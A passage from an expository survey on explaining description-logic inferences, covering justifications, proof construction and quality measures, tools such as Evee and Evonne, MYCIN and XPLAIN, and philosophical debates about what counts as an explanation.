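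A further check showed that this justification was the only one, so deleting any of the six axioms would have eliminated the error. But deleting the axiom that makes finger structures parts of the hand would also have removed the correct conclusion about injuries. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn blame the definitions of the two amputations, which should have referred to the entire finger and the entire hand. A reader can see this misuse of the triplets in the six axioms, since both definitions name a structure class. But a justification does not mark any of its axioms as false, so after the search had reduced 379,704 candidates to six, someone who knew what an amputation is had to decide which of the six were wrong.

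Earlier papers had already blamed the SEP triplets. The six axioms confirmed this and showed which statements were involved. Peñaloza reports that SNOMED CT no longer contains the error. The triplets are still in use, as described in SNOMED International's *Anatomical Concept Model*, a training guide that follows the January 2026 editorial rules. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn had recommended a slightly more expressive logic that can state the rule about parts directly, which would make the triplets unnecessary.

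### Laconic justifications

Some of the six axioms contain more than the conclusion needs. The amputation error would follow even without the clauses that make finger structures digit structures and parts of the hand parts of the upper extremity. An ordinary justification still includes these clauses because it is made up of whole axioms.

Horridge and colleagues describe a finer kind of justification, called laconic, in which no axiom has a superfluous part and every remaining part is as weak as it can be without losing the conclusion. The last two axioms about the finger shrink to "every finger structure is a part of the hand" and "every part of the hand is a hand structure". The definitions shrink too, since the conclusion uses each of them in only one direction. It depends on what follows from being an amputation of finger without thumb, and on what is enough for being an amputation of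 a hand.

A related form, the precise justification, puts each remaining part into its own axiom. Horridge and colleagues intend laconic justifications for understanding a conclusion and precise ones for repairing the ontology, where an engineer may want to change one clause and keep the rest. Peñaloza agrees that fine detail helps with repairs, but thinks a reader who only wants to understand a conclusion may be better off with a coarser view that merges several axioms into one. Which view is right probably depends on the axioms, because trimming helps when they are long and full of irrelevant clauses but not when the justification is a long chain of short ones.

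Finer justifications also correct for how axioms happen to be written, since an axiom can look essential only because its author joined two statements with "and". In the example with 30 axioms, an engineer could replace each fork Cᵢ ⊑ Aᵢ ⊓ Bᵢ with the two axioms Cᵢ ⊑ Aᵢ and Cᵢ ⊑ Bᵢ. The knowledge base would mean the same, and C₀ ⊑ C₁₀ would still have 1,024 justifications. But no axiom would belong to all of them, so deleting any single axiom would leave the conclusion in place.

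The weakened axioms in a laconic justification are consequences of the knowledge base and may not appear in it word for word, so an engineer has to trace them back to the originals before changing anything. There are also far too many possible weakenings to check them all, so in practice software checks only those that closely resemble the original axioms. Even then, it usually finds many more laconic justifications than ordinary ones. Horridge and colleagues report that computing all of these for a conclusion typically took tens of seconds on a laptop.

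### The steps between the axioms

No matter how finely software trims a justification, it is still a set of premises. Borgwardt concludes that justifications are often enough but that users sometimes need proofs. Koopmann's explanation is that a justification shows which axioms are responsible for a conclusion, but not how they are responsible.

A pharmacist given the list {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8} has to work out that axioms 1 and 6 belong together, that axioms 2 and 8 do too, and that axiom 3 applies only after a conclusion has been drawn from each pair. Horridge and colleagues describe this as having to "fill in the gaps". It is easy enough with eight short axioms, but many people fail when the axioms interact in less obvious ways.

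## Proofs: how the conclusion follows step by step

A proof fills these gaps by deriving one intermediate statement after another from the axioms until it reaches the conclusion. A reader can check each step separately. The steps usually follow a short list of inference rules. *Finding Good Proofs for Description Logic Entailments Using Recursive Quality Measures* (Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues, 2021) gives a simplified version of the rules that ELK uses for EL. The names below are informal, and ⊤ stands for the class that contains everything.

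| Rule | From | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | C ⊑ D and the axiom D ⊑ E | C ⊑ E |
| Join | C ⊑ D and C ⊑ E | C ⊑ D ⊓ E |
| Split | C ⊑ D ⊓ E | C ⊑ D, and likewise C ⊑ E |
| Relation | C ⊑ ∃r.D and D ⊑ E | C ⊑ ∃r.E |
| Start | nothing | C ⊑ C and C ⊑ ⊤ |

The same rules work for individuals. The chain rule takes C(a) and the axiom C ⊑ D and yields D(a), and the relation rule takes r(a,b) and C(b) and yields (∃r.C)(a). With three of the rules, the pharmacy's alert has this proof:

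| Line | Statement | Rule | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Penicillin(d1) | Chain | axioms 6 and 1 |
| b | (∃contains.Penicillin)(p1) | Relation | axiom 5 and line a |
| c | PenicillinAllergic(anna) | Chain | axioms 8 and 2 |
| d | (∃prescribedTo.PenicillinAllergic)(p1) | Relation | axiom 7 and line c |
| e | (Prescription ⊓ ∃contains.Penicillin ⊓ ∃prescribedTo.PenicillinAllergic)(p1) | Join | axiom 4, lines b and d |
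| f | Contraindicated(p1) | Chain | line e and axiom 3 |

Line e joins three statements at once to save space, whereas ELK joins two at a time and would need an extra step. The pharmacist no longer has to work out which axioms belong together. The proof also shows which lines depend on an axiom the pharmacist doubts. If the pharmacist rejects axiom 8, lines c to f lose their support, but lines a and b still prove that p1 contains a penicillin.

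### What counts as a proof

Koopmann treats a proof as a graph whose nodes are statements. Each step links a set of premises to one conclusion, and the graph has to meet five conditions:

- Every step is sound, so its premises entail its conclusion.
- Every statement that no step derives is an axiom of the knowledge base.
- The graph has no cycles.
- Only one statement, the final conclusion, is not a premise of any further step.
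- No statement has more than one derivation.

The ban on cycles excludes circular arguments. Suppose the pharmacy also had a class PenicillinIntolerant and an axiom making it equivalent to PenicillinAllergic. The step from "Anna is allergic" to "Anna is intolerant" would be sound, and so would the reverse. A graph with only those two steps would use each statement to support the other, without any evidence about Anna.

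A derivation structure has to meet only the first two conditions. It is the graph of all the steps that a set of rules allows, so it may contain cycles and several derivations of one statement. Software selects a proof from this graph. For example, when the pharmacy imports Anna's hospital record as axiom H, PenicillinAllergic(anna) appears in the structure both as an axiom and as the conclusion of a step from axioms 2 and 8, and a proof uses only one of the two.

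None of this limits how large a step may be. Deriving Contraindicated(p1) from axioms 1 to 8 in a single step is sound and meets all five conditions, so a justification with its conclusion is already a proof. Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues (2020) accept this in *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments* and add that such a short proof can sometimes be the most effective explanation. But because steps can be any size, proofs are comparable in size only if they use the same rules. Otherwise the one-step proof, with nine statements, would rank as smaller than the six-step proof above, which has fourteen.

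### Measures of a good proof

The following table compares two proofs of the alert, one that derives Anna's allergy from the pharmacy's record and one that takes it from the hospital.

| Measure | What it counts | Pharmacy record | Hospital record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | statements, each counted once | 14 | 12 |
| Tree size | statements, counted again at each reuse | 14 | 12 |
| Depth | steps on the longest path from an axiom to the conclusion | 4 | 4 |
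| Axioms used | statements taken from the knowledge base | 8 | 7 |

Each measure matters for a different task. Somebody who doesn't know the ontology has to read the whole proof, so size matters. An engineer tracing an absurd conclusion back along the most suspicious branch cares more about depth. The number of axioms is the number of entries somebody would have to verify. The hospital record doesn't reduce the depth, because the branch about the drug is still four steps long.

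Size and tree size differ only when a proof uses a statement more than once. For example, "every amoxicillin is a penicillin" and "every penicillin is an antibiotic" together imply that every amoxicillin is an antibiotic. Combining this with the first statement gives the conclusion that every amoxicillin is both a penicillin and an antibiotic. The proof has four statements but uses the first one twice, so its size is four and its tree size is five. Ontology editors often display proofs as trees, which repeat a statement wherever the proof uses it, so the tree size is the number of statements the user has to scroll through.

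### Why the smallest proof is hard to find

Alrabbaa and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding a proof of the smallest size is NP-hard, even for EL with ELK's rules.

Suppose every wholesaler in class A holds four certificates, U₁ to U₄. A holder of U₁ meets all three of the pharmacy's requirements, S₁, S₂ and S₃. The other certificates each cover one requirement. Anyone who meets all three requirements is an approved supplier, B. A proof of A ⊑ B has to derive A ⊑ S₁, A ⊑ S₂ and A ⊑ S₃, and it can use any suitable certificate for each. A proof that uses U₁ throughout needs the axiom A ⊑ U₁ only once and has 11 statements, compared with 13 for a proof that uses the other three certificates.

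The choice is obvious with four certificates. With hundreds, each covering a different mix of requirements, the smallest proof is the one that covers every requirement with the fewest certificates. Finding it is the hitting-set problem, which is NP-hard. The choices interact, because a certificate that looks wasteful for one requirement may also cover the next, which then needs no certificate of its own.

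Tree size removes the interaction. A proof that uses A ⊑ U₁ three times has to count it three times, so both proofs have a tree size of 13, and software can choose a certificate for each requirement separately. The definition is recursive. For a statement s with premises s₁, …, sₖ,

treesize(s) = 1 if s is an axiom, and otherwise treesize(s) = 1 + treesize(s₁) + … + treesize(sₖ).

The best proof of a statement therefore always contains the best proofs of its premises. Alrabbaa and colleagues exploit this with a variant of Dijkstra's algorithm, the usual method for finding shortest routes on a map:

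1. Give every axiom a proof of weight 1, consisting of the axiom itself, and put all the axioms on a waiting list.
2. Take the statement with the lightest proof off the list. Its proof is now final.
3. Look at every available step that has this statement as a premise. If the other premises are final too, combine their proofs into a proof of the step's conclusion and add 1 to the total weight.
4. If the conclusion had no proof yet, or only a heavier one, record the new proof and put the conclusion on the list.
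5. Repeat from step 2 until the statement to be proved comes off the list.

In the pharmacy with the hospital record, "Anna is allergic" starts with weight 1 because it is axiom H. The algorithm later finds the derivation from axioms 2 and 8 but discards it because its weight is 3. "d1 is a penicillin" gets weight 3, and "p1 contains a penicillin" gets 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. "p1 is for someone allergic" gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Joining these two with axiom 4 gives 1 + 1 + 5 + 3 = 10, and applying axiom 3 gives 1 + 10 + 1 = 12, which is the tree size in the table.

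Step 2 can treat a proof as final because combining proofs only adds weight. Any proof found later contains a part at least as heavy as the proof just taken off the list, so it can't be lighter. Each statement comes off the list only once, and the search takes polynomial time in the size of the derivation structure. Alrabbaa and colleagues (2021) extend the method to every measure that software can compute from the premises' values and that never falls when one of those values rises. Depth is one such measure. An axiom has depth 0, and a derived statement's depth is 1 plus the greatest depth among its premises.

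These results are for rules such as ELK's, which allow only polynomially many possible steps. ELI extends EL with inverse relations, so an axiom can also use prescribedTo in reverse, from a patient to a prescription. Its rules may allow exponentially many possible steps. In that case, deciding whether a proof exists within a given limit is NExpTime-complete for size and ExpTime-complete for depth. For tree size, polynomial memory is enough, though deciding may still take exponential time.

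The difference between size and tree size may matter little in practice. Alrabbaa and colleagues computed both kinds of smallest proof for 1,573 conclusions from real ontologies, one for each distinct pattern of axioms. In every case, the proof with the smallest tree size was the smallest proof written out as a tree. Savings like the one from U₁ seem to be rare in real ontologies, at least in that sample. Koopmann adds that software usually finds even the proof of smallest size without a noticeable delay.

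### Proofs from reasoners without readable rules

Tableau reasoners supply no derivation structure of this kind. Two techniques build proofs with such a reasoner as a black box.

Horridge, Parsia and Sattler, in *Justification Oriented Proofs in OWL*, start from a justification and guess the steps in between. One of their examples comes from a real ontology in which the class Person is necessarily empty, for these reasons:

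- No person is a movie.
- Everything R-rated is a "CatMovie", and every CatMovie is a movie.
- By definition, a thing is R-rated if it has a thriller script or if all its violence levels are high.
- Whatever has a violence level is a movie.

Some people who saw this list doubted that it was a justification. The missing step is that the axioms imply everything is a movie. As with the empty box, a thing with no violence level counts as having only high ones, so it is R-rated and therefore a movie. A thing with a violence level is a movie by the last axiom. Since no person is a movie, there can't be any people.

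To find such an idea, the software generates candidate statements from the terms in the justification and uses the reasoner to discard those that don't follow. It then looks for a simpler justification of the conclusion that includes some of the remaining candidates. A formula scores complexity by adding 10 points for each type of axiom and each type of logical symbol, and 50 for certain traps, such as a class that contains everything although no axiom states this. In the movie example, the last step becomes "no person is a movie, and everything is a movie". The software then explains "everything is a movie" in the same way, and repeats this until only axioms are left.

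The search can produce lemmas that are easy to read but useless. If the axioms force a class A to be empty, then "every A is an E" and "no A is an E" both follow, whatever E is. Together they make a very short proof that A is empty, but they don't explain why. To avoid this, Horridge and colleagues take most lemmas only from sets of axioms that do not force any class to be empty or to contain everything.

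Guessing can be slow. Horridge and colleagues' program averaged between 0.1 and 4 seconds per proof on eight of nine ontologies, but about four minutes on the ninth, a biological ontology called Tambis. They still prefer this approach to proofs from fixed rules, because people who work with ontologies already know how to read axioms but would have to learn the rules.

Elimination proofs replace guessing with a systematic procedure. Software begins with a justification and removes one term at a time, keeping whatever the conclusion needs, until only the terms of the conclusion are left. For the pharmacy's alert, this could give:

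1. Remove Amoxicillin. Axioms 1 and 6 become "d1 is a penicillin".
2. Remove HasRecordedReaction. Axioms 2 and 8 become "Anna is allergic to penicillin".
3. Remove Penicillin. Axioms 3 and 5 and the result of step 1 become "if p1 is a prescription for someone allergic to penicillin, it is contraindicated".
4. Remove PenicillinAllergic. The results of steps 2 and 3 and axiom 7 become "if p1 is a prescription, it is contraindicated".
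5. Remove Prescription. The result of step 4 and axiom 4 become "p1 is contraindicated".

This proof is one step shorter than the earlier one, but the conditional statements in steps 3 and 4 need "not" and "or", so they are in ALC although all the axioms are in EL. The steps also follow no fixed list of rules. Alrabbaa and colleagues counted 362 different patterns of inference in the proofs that the tool LETHE produced for the 1,573 conclusions. Readers of elimination proofs may therefore have to work out an unfamiliar kind of step each time, whereas ELK's proofs use only a few rules, which readers can learn once.

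The order of removal also matters, because removing a relation hides all the reasoning about the things it leads to. The software therefore leaves most relations until late. Some terms cannot be removed. Suppose that every penguin is a bird and every bird has a parent that is a bird. Without the word "bird", we would have to state that every penguin has a parent, that this parent has a parent, and so on forever, which no finite set of ALC axioms can express. The software described in *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2022) stops trying to remove a term after ten seconds by default, keeps it for now and tries another.

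### Explaining in a chosen vocabulary

Removing terms can also produce an explanation with no chain of steps. Suppose an engineer asks why every prescription that contains amoxicillin and is for someone with a recorded reaction is contraindicated. A short answer is that every such prescription contains a penicillin and is for someone allergic to penicillin. This halfway point is an interpolant. For a knowledge base K that entails C ⊑ D, and a chosen set of terms Σ, an interpolant is a class I that uses only terms from Σ and satisfies

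K ⊨ C ⊑ I and K ⊨ I ⊑ D.

In the example, I is Prescription ⊓ ∃contains.Penicillin ⊓ ∃prescribedTo.PenicillinAllergic, and Σ contains only the five terms that appear in it. Someone who knows those terms gets an answer that leaves out the codes for particular drugs or records. But if Σ omits PenicillinAllergic, no interpolant exists, because the remaining terms can't express what is wrong with the prescription.

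For EL and ALC, software can test in advance whether a vocabulary Σ is rich enough. It copies the axioms and D, gives every term outside Σ a new name in the copy, and uses the reasoner to check whether C ⊑ D′ follows from the original and copied axioms together, where D′ is the renamed D. The original and the copy share only the terms in Σ, so any connection between C and D′ has to pass through those terms.

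The test fails for some richer logics, including ALC with axioms that make one relation a special case of another. *Computation of Interpolants for Description Logic Concepts in Hard Cases* (2025) gives the first elementary algorithms for constructing interpolants in such logics. A tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds their running time, which is a weak guarantee. *Interpolation in Knowledge Representation* (2025) describes the explanation of class inclusions as a classical application of interpolants, but Koopmann knows of no dedicated tool that computes them in practice. Software can obtain them indirectly from programs such as LETHE.

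### One conclusion, three shapes of proof

Even within EL, the choice of rules affects the proof a reader sees. In *The Shape of EL Proofs*, Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2025) generated proofs for the same 1,573 conclusions with three sets of rules: ELK's, those in a standard textbook on description logics, and those that Baader, Brandt and Lutz published in 2005.

The main difference is in the chain rule. ELK and the 2005 rules extend a result by one axiom at a time, whereas the textbook rules can also combine two derived statements. Take a chain of eight axioms from A₁ ⊑ A₂ to A₈ ⊑ A₉. ELK derives A₁ ⊑ A₃, then A₁ ⊑ A₄, and so on, reaching A₁ ⊑ A₉ at a depth of seven. The textbook rules can join the axioms in pairs, then join those results in pairs, then join the last two, which gives a proof with a depth of three and the same number of statements, 15.

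A reader going through ELK's proof from top to bottom has to remember only two statements at once, the latest result and the next axiom. The paired proof requires up to four, because the reader must remember some results until the ones they combine with are derived. Alrabbaa and colleagues measure this with a proof's "cutwidth", the most links that any horizontal cut between two lines would sever when the lines are in the best possible order. The textbook proofs had a greater cutwidth than ELK's in 1,486 of the 1,573 cases and never a smaller one. They were also shallower than ELK's in 1,503 cases and deeper in only eight.

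ELK's proofs are therefore better for reading line by line. The textbook proofs suit a tree diagram because they need less scrolling and an engineer following one branch back to a bad axiom passes through fewer intermediate statements. ELK's steps also tend to be simpler. To apply an axiom with two conditions, ELK first joins the conditions and then uses the axiom, while the other two sets of rules do both in one step. Even with the extra steps, ELK's proofs were smaller than the textbook proofs in 584 cases and smaller than those from the 2005 rules in 1,025. The 2005 rules had no particular advantage.

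The program that applied the rules returned only one proof per conclusion and seemed to return mostly shallow ones. The textbook rules also allow proofs that are more linear, so some of the difference in shape comes from the program. The comparison measured only the proofs themselves and did not test them with readers.

### Evee and Evonne

Evee is a set of plug-ins for Protégé, a widely used ontology editor. The user clicks a question mark next to a conclusion and chooses a type of proof from a menu, such as an optimised ELK proof or an elimination proof. The conclusion then appears as the top line of a folding list, and clicking the triangle beside a line reveals its premises. If the user cancels a long search, Evee shows the best proof found so far, if any, with a warning that a better one may exist.

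*Evonne* (Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues, 2022) describes a web application of the same name that draws the proof as a diagram, with coloured boxes for statements and grey boxes for steps. Clicking a grey box in an ELK proof displays the rule and highlights the matching parts of the statements. The user can switch from the tree to a vertical list, or to a view that initially folds the whole proof into a single box between the axioms and the conclusion. In that view, the user pulls out steps one at a time from either end.

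Evonne can also hide what the user presumably knows. The user supplies a list of familiar terms, and Evonne omits the derivation of any statement that contains only those terms. A test on 2,000 conclusions from SNOMED CT used published term lists for purposes such as general practice, and the omissions shortened 770 of the proofs.

However, a user can know the terms in a statement without knowing that the statement is true. A pharmacist knows the term PenicillinAllergic, so under the same rule, the pharmacy's proof would present "Anna is allergic to penicillin" as known and hide axioms 2 and 8, the two that the pharmacist has most reason to question.

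## The view that a rule trace leaves out the reasons

Showing axiom 2 would not settle the pharmacist's doubts about it, because the proof includes no reason for treating a recorded reaction as an allergy. Critics of early expert systems considered this a general failing. They argued that users could learn what a program did from a list of the rules it applied, but not why doing so was sensible.

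### MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands

MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s, helped doctors identify the bacteria behind an infection and choose antibiotics. Its rules had the form "if these findings hold, there is evidence for this conclusion", usually with a number for the strength of the evidence. The program worked backwards from a goal, such as the identity of an organism. It looked for rules that could settle it, turned their conditions into further goals, and prompted the doctor when it needed a fact. It stored each goal and the rules it had tried in a "history tree".

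Two commands let the doctor explore this tree. WHY moved up the tree from a question, showing the rule that needed the answer and the goal behind that rule. HOW moved down from a conclusion, showing the rules or answers that supported it.

Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, give an example in which MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the screen shows that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It also shows that MYCIN has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. The rest of rule 37 follows, under which there is "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. A second WHY brings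 up rule 3, which uses the category to work out the organism's identity. The doctor then types HOW to find out how MYCIN reached the finding about oxygen, and the screen cites rule 27. For the gram stain, it shows only "You said so" and the number of the earlier question.

MYCIN generated these displays from its rules. Every rule combined functions from a library of 60, and each function had an English template, so the program could translate a new rule without further work. The text therefore matched the rules the program used, but it could not include anything those rules left out.

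### What Clancey found missing

William Clancey joined the project in 1975 and soon got stuck on a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to young children. He recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) that he knew what all the words meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct. The rule exists because the drug settles in developing bones and discolours the permanent teeth. MYCIN's rules mentioned neither bones nor teeth, so WHY could display the rule but not the reason for it.

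Clancey later built GUIDON, a program to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, and found that MYCIN's explanations helped students surprisingly little. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, describes what was missing, including the support for a rule, such as the facts about bones and teeth. A doctor who knows the support can tell when to break the rule. If only tetracycline would stop an infection that could kill a child, the drug is worth giving even though it discolours teeth. Likewise, a doctor who knows what axiom 3 protects Anna from can weigh that danger against the danger of leaving an infection untreated.

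Clancey found that physicians very often couldn't explain the rules they followed either. People often describe such rules as "compiled" from deeper knowledge, but the physicians had not consciously worked through the steps behind them and then left them out. Those steps are much the same in every patient, so physicians don't need to think about them in ordinary cases. A rule can therefore work well without its reason, and the objection is about the system's explanations, not its accuracy.

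Some rules also need very little support because they state common knowledge, such as that a male patient is not pregnant, or only a definition. Clancey thinks naming the kind of rule is enough for these. In the pharmacy example, axiom 1 just classifies a drug, whereas axioms 2 and 3 depend on how allergies work. MYCIN's numbers needed support too, because they generally mixed the probability of a diagnosis with the importance of considering it when choosing a treatment, and a doctor who sees "0.8" can't separate the two.

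A rule trace also leaves out strategy, including why the system asks its questions in a particular order. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It could ask about alcoholism before steroids only because rule 535 came before rule 543. The order of conditions within a rule was more deliberate. The alcoholism rule first checks that the patient is over 17, so that MYCIN doesn't ask about a child's drinking. But the rule doesn't show that the age condition is there to avoid a silly question rather than to serve as medical evidence.

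This second complaint mostly does not apply to description logics. Reordering the conditions of axiom 3 does not change the conclusions, and an assumption that alcoholics are adults would need its own axiom, which people could see and dispute. Only a system that interviews its users would have a question order to explain. The complaint about support applies in full, because a description-logic proof takes its axioms as given.

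It is also unclear where support should stop. An explanation of the tetracycline rule could continue into the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone. Clancey answers that people are satisfied once an explanation reaches something familiar, and most already know why blackened teeth are undesirable. He tested the idea with a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the usual course of an infection. For the rule about alcoholism, its explanation was that alcoholics can inhale organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs, and that their defences are weak.

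In 1993 Clancey no longer thought such reasons objectively proved a rule correct, since people can find any number of reasons for or against one. He recommended instead recording what had gone wrong with the rule's previous version. For axiom 2, someone might record that the pharmacy once relied on confirmed diagnoses and missed several real allergies. The note wouldn't prove the axiom, but an engineer could learn from it what might happen if someone deleted the axiom.

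### XPLAIN and the price of keeping the reasons

*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes a system that keeps the reasons a rule trace leaves out. The test case was an older MIT program that advised doctors on digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to a poisonous one. In 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows try the older program and ask questions aloud. Some asked how it had calculated a figure. Others asked why it recommended something, such as temporarily reducing the dose, or what one of its questions meant. The trials were informal, but they showed that users wanted more than a description of the method.

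The older program produced explanations by translating its code into English. For a patient with myxedema, a thyroid disease, it listed four changes to its variables, one of which set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. The other three were bookkeeping, and the explanation did not state plainly that the patient would get a lower dose.

XPLAIN instead writes the advice program itself and remembers how it did so. It starts from two bodies of knowledge:

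- The domain model contains causes and effects. Too much digitalis makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker ("increased automaticity"), which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. Low potassium and high calcium in the blood also increase automaticity.
- The domain principles are general methods. One of them is to reduce the dose of a drug if the patient has a condition that adds to one of the drug's dangerous effects.

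XPLAIN searches the model for conditions that fit this principle, finds low potassium and high calcium, and writes a check for each into the program. If the doctor asks why the program asks for the potassium level, XPLAIN displays the causal chain from low potassium to fibrillation and explains that the program lowers the dose because digitalis has the same effect. If the doctor then asks about calcium, XPLAIN gives a shorter explanation that points out the similarity to potassium.

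Swartout reports that working out how to represent all this knowledge was a major effort, after which generating the program was relatively easy. XPLAIN rebuilt only parts of the older program, mainly those that adjust the dose for sensitive patients and look for signs of poisoning. It did not yet cover how well the treatment was working or how the body gets rid of the drug. XPLAIN also leaves some choices unexplained. For example, it can display the formula that lowers a dose from 0.25 to 0.20 for a patient with high calcium, but the display doesn't include a reason for multiplying by 0.8 rather than 0.7.

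The work also exposed a medical mistake. The older program treated myxedema as a condition that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis. Myxedema did not fit the causal pattern of the other sensitivities, and when Swartout's team checked the medical literature, they found that it slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys. Neches, Swartout and Moore argue more generally in *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems* that recording the reasoning behind a system's design makes the system easier to maintain as well as to explain.

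Supporters of derivations can take encouragement from XPLAIN, since the missing reasons turned out to be further statements that a knowledge base could hold. The pharmacy could replace axiom 3 with two axioms:

- 3a. A prescription that contains a penicillin and is for someone allergic to penicillin risks a severe immune reaction.
- 3b. A prescription that risks a severe immune reaction is contraindicated.

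Every derivation of the alert would then include the danger to Anna. But Clancey recommends storing support alongside the rules, even if this partly duplicates them, because experts usually go straight from findings to a diagnosis and need the causal explanation mainly to check it or to handle unusual cases. If the pharmacy follows this advice and keeps axiom 3, the alert has two justifications, one with eight axioms and one with nine. Software that shows the shortest justification or the smallest proof will choose the one without the reason. A user who wants the reason has to ask why axiom 3 holds, and the software then has to ignore the trivial answer that axiom 3 is already in the knowledge base.

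### An experiment with auditors

*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) tested whether explanations change what users believe about a system's conclusions. Twenty practising auditors evaluated an expert system's output in a laboratory. The experiment compared three types of explanation: a trace of the reasoning, a justification, and an account of the system's strategy. "Justification" here means the reason behind a rule, like the discoloured teeth behind the tetracycline rule, not a minimal set of axioms.

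Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes most. This supports Clancey and Swartout on what users find convincing, but the study included only twenty people from one profession and doesn't show that they made better decisions. Ye and Johnson expect similar results in other fields where decisions have serious consequences, depend on judgement and are hard to verify. In such fields, a convincing reason could also lead people to accept bad advice. A pharmacist who learns how dangerous penicillin allergies are might trust the alert more, even though the danger has no bearing on whether Anna has one.

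### Valid derivations that explain nothing

Some philosophers object to treating derivations as explanations, and adding more axioms would not answer their objections. The modern debate about scientific explanation began with Carl Hempel's "deductive-nomological" model, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*. In this model, explaining something means deducing it from true premises, at least one of which must be a law of nature that the deduction needs. For example, we can deduce that a sample of gas expanded from the fact that it was heated at constant pressure and the law that all gases expand when heated at constant pressure. Hempel thought that such an argument gives understanding because it shows that the event "was to be expected".

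A justification has nearly the same form as an explanation in Hempel's model. It entails its conclusion, and it needs all its axioms, including any general ones, to do so. Counterexamples to Hempel's model therefore also cast doubt on the idea that a justification is an explanation.

The best-known counterexample is a flagpole. If a pole has height h and the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, the pole's shadow has length s = h / tan θ. When the sun is about 27 degrees up, tan θ is about 0.5, and a pole 10 metres high casts a shadow 20 metres long. The height of the pole, the position of the sun and the laws of light explain the shadow's length. But the same laws give h = s × tan θ, so anyone can deduce from the 20-metre shadow and the sun's angle that the pole is 10 metres high. This deduction is just as valid and meets all of Hempel's conditions, yet the shadow doesn't explain why the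 pole is that high. The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued that this is because the pole causes the shadow and not the other way round.

Definitions in description logics allow the same reversal. Suppose the pharmacy defines an allergy to penicillin by the antibodies that produce it:

PenicillinAllergic ≡ ∃hasAntibody.PenicillinAntibody

The symbol ≡ means that ⊑ holds in both directions. If a blood test finds these antibodies in Ben, the system can deduce that he is allergic, and the antibodies explain the allergy. For Anna, the system starts from the recorded reaction, deduces from axiom 2 that she is allergic, and then deduces from the definition that she has antibodies. This proof is an absurd answer to "Why does Anna have these antibodies?" If she has them, they caused the reaction, which led to the entry in her record, so the proof runs from effect to cause. The entry is evidence of the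 antibodies, as the shadow is evidence of the pole's height. A proof's size and depth do not distinguish causes from evidence, and a reasoner treats a relation called "causes" like any other relation.

In another of Salmon's examples, a rule contains an irrelevant condition. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, and John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so he fails to get pregnant. A justification built from these premises has to mention the pills because the rule requires them. Minimality removes axioms that the conclusion doesn't need, but not a pointless condition inside a needed axiom. Laconic justifications trim the axioms themselves, but they also keep the condition. They make each axiom as weak as possible, and the rule without the pills is stronger because it covers all men.

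These examples are a weaker objection to the pharmacy's alert than to the statement about Anna's antibodies. Hempel and his critics wanted to explain why things happen, but explaining a decision can also mean giving the grounds for it. The pharmacy's rules determine whether a prescription counts as contraindicated, so those rules and the facts that meet their conditions are a reasonable answer to why p1 is contraindicated. Many conclusions in ontologies are classifications of this kind. Users go wrong when they take an intermediate step, such as Anna's allergy, as an account of what happened in her body.

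Some philosophers responded to the flagpole example by keeping the requirement of a derivation and looking for a further condition, and XPLAIN's causal model could be one way to supply it. A more radical response is that explanations don't need derivations at all. Michael Scriven pointed out that someone can explain why an inkwell tipped over by saying that a knee hit the desk, without mentioning any law. Hempel replied that this explanation tacitly relies on a law. Even if he was right, the person who asked about the ink probably didn't need to hear the law, just as Anna may be satisfied with "You've reacted to penicillin before."

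### Why this and not that?

People typically explain things with short answers like this one, according to Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research. Miller finds that people rarely expect a complete list of causes and instead select a few, often with some bias. They want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and a statistical generalisation does not satisfy them unless they also learn what causes it. Explanations are also social, because the explainer adapts them to what the other person seems to believe.

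Justifications are minimal, but they aren't selective in Miller's sense, because they can't leave out what the listener already knows. The justification for the alert has to include the axiom that p1 is for Anna, which she hardly needs to be told. Leaving it out would make the explanation better for her, but she could no longer check that nothing is missing. Software can offer a short answer and keep the full proof available, but it then has to choose what goes into the short answer. Entailment doesn't help with that choice, because all eight axioms are equally necessary.

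Contrast is easier to define formally. Suppose Ben also has a prescription for amoxicillin, p2, and the system raises no alert for it. Anna asks why she can't have the drug when Ben can. Philosophers call what needs explaining the fact (the alert for p1) and the alternative the foil (an alert for p2). The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that such questions are often easier to answer than a plain "why", because only the difference between the two cases matters (*Explainable AI*, 2017).

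One could answer Anna by giving a justification for the alert on p1 and, separately, using abduction to find statements that would produce an alert on p2. *Can You Tell the Difference?* (Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) shows why these two answers may not fit together. In its example, job candidates get an interview if they are qualified and have published in a journal, and they count as qualified if they lead a research group or have funding. Alice has a journal article, a group and funding. Bob has only a paper that was not published in a journal. A justification may cite Alice's group while abduction suggests that Bob needs funding, so the reader has to compare two different ways of being qualified.

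Koopmann and colleagues instead look for one pattern of facts that fits both people. The pattern must produce the conclusion for Alice from facts that hold, and it would produce the same conclusion for Bob if the missing facts were added. They then split the pattern into what the two have in common and what only Alice has. Both have published, but only Alice's publication is in a journal and only Alice has funding.

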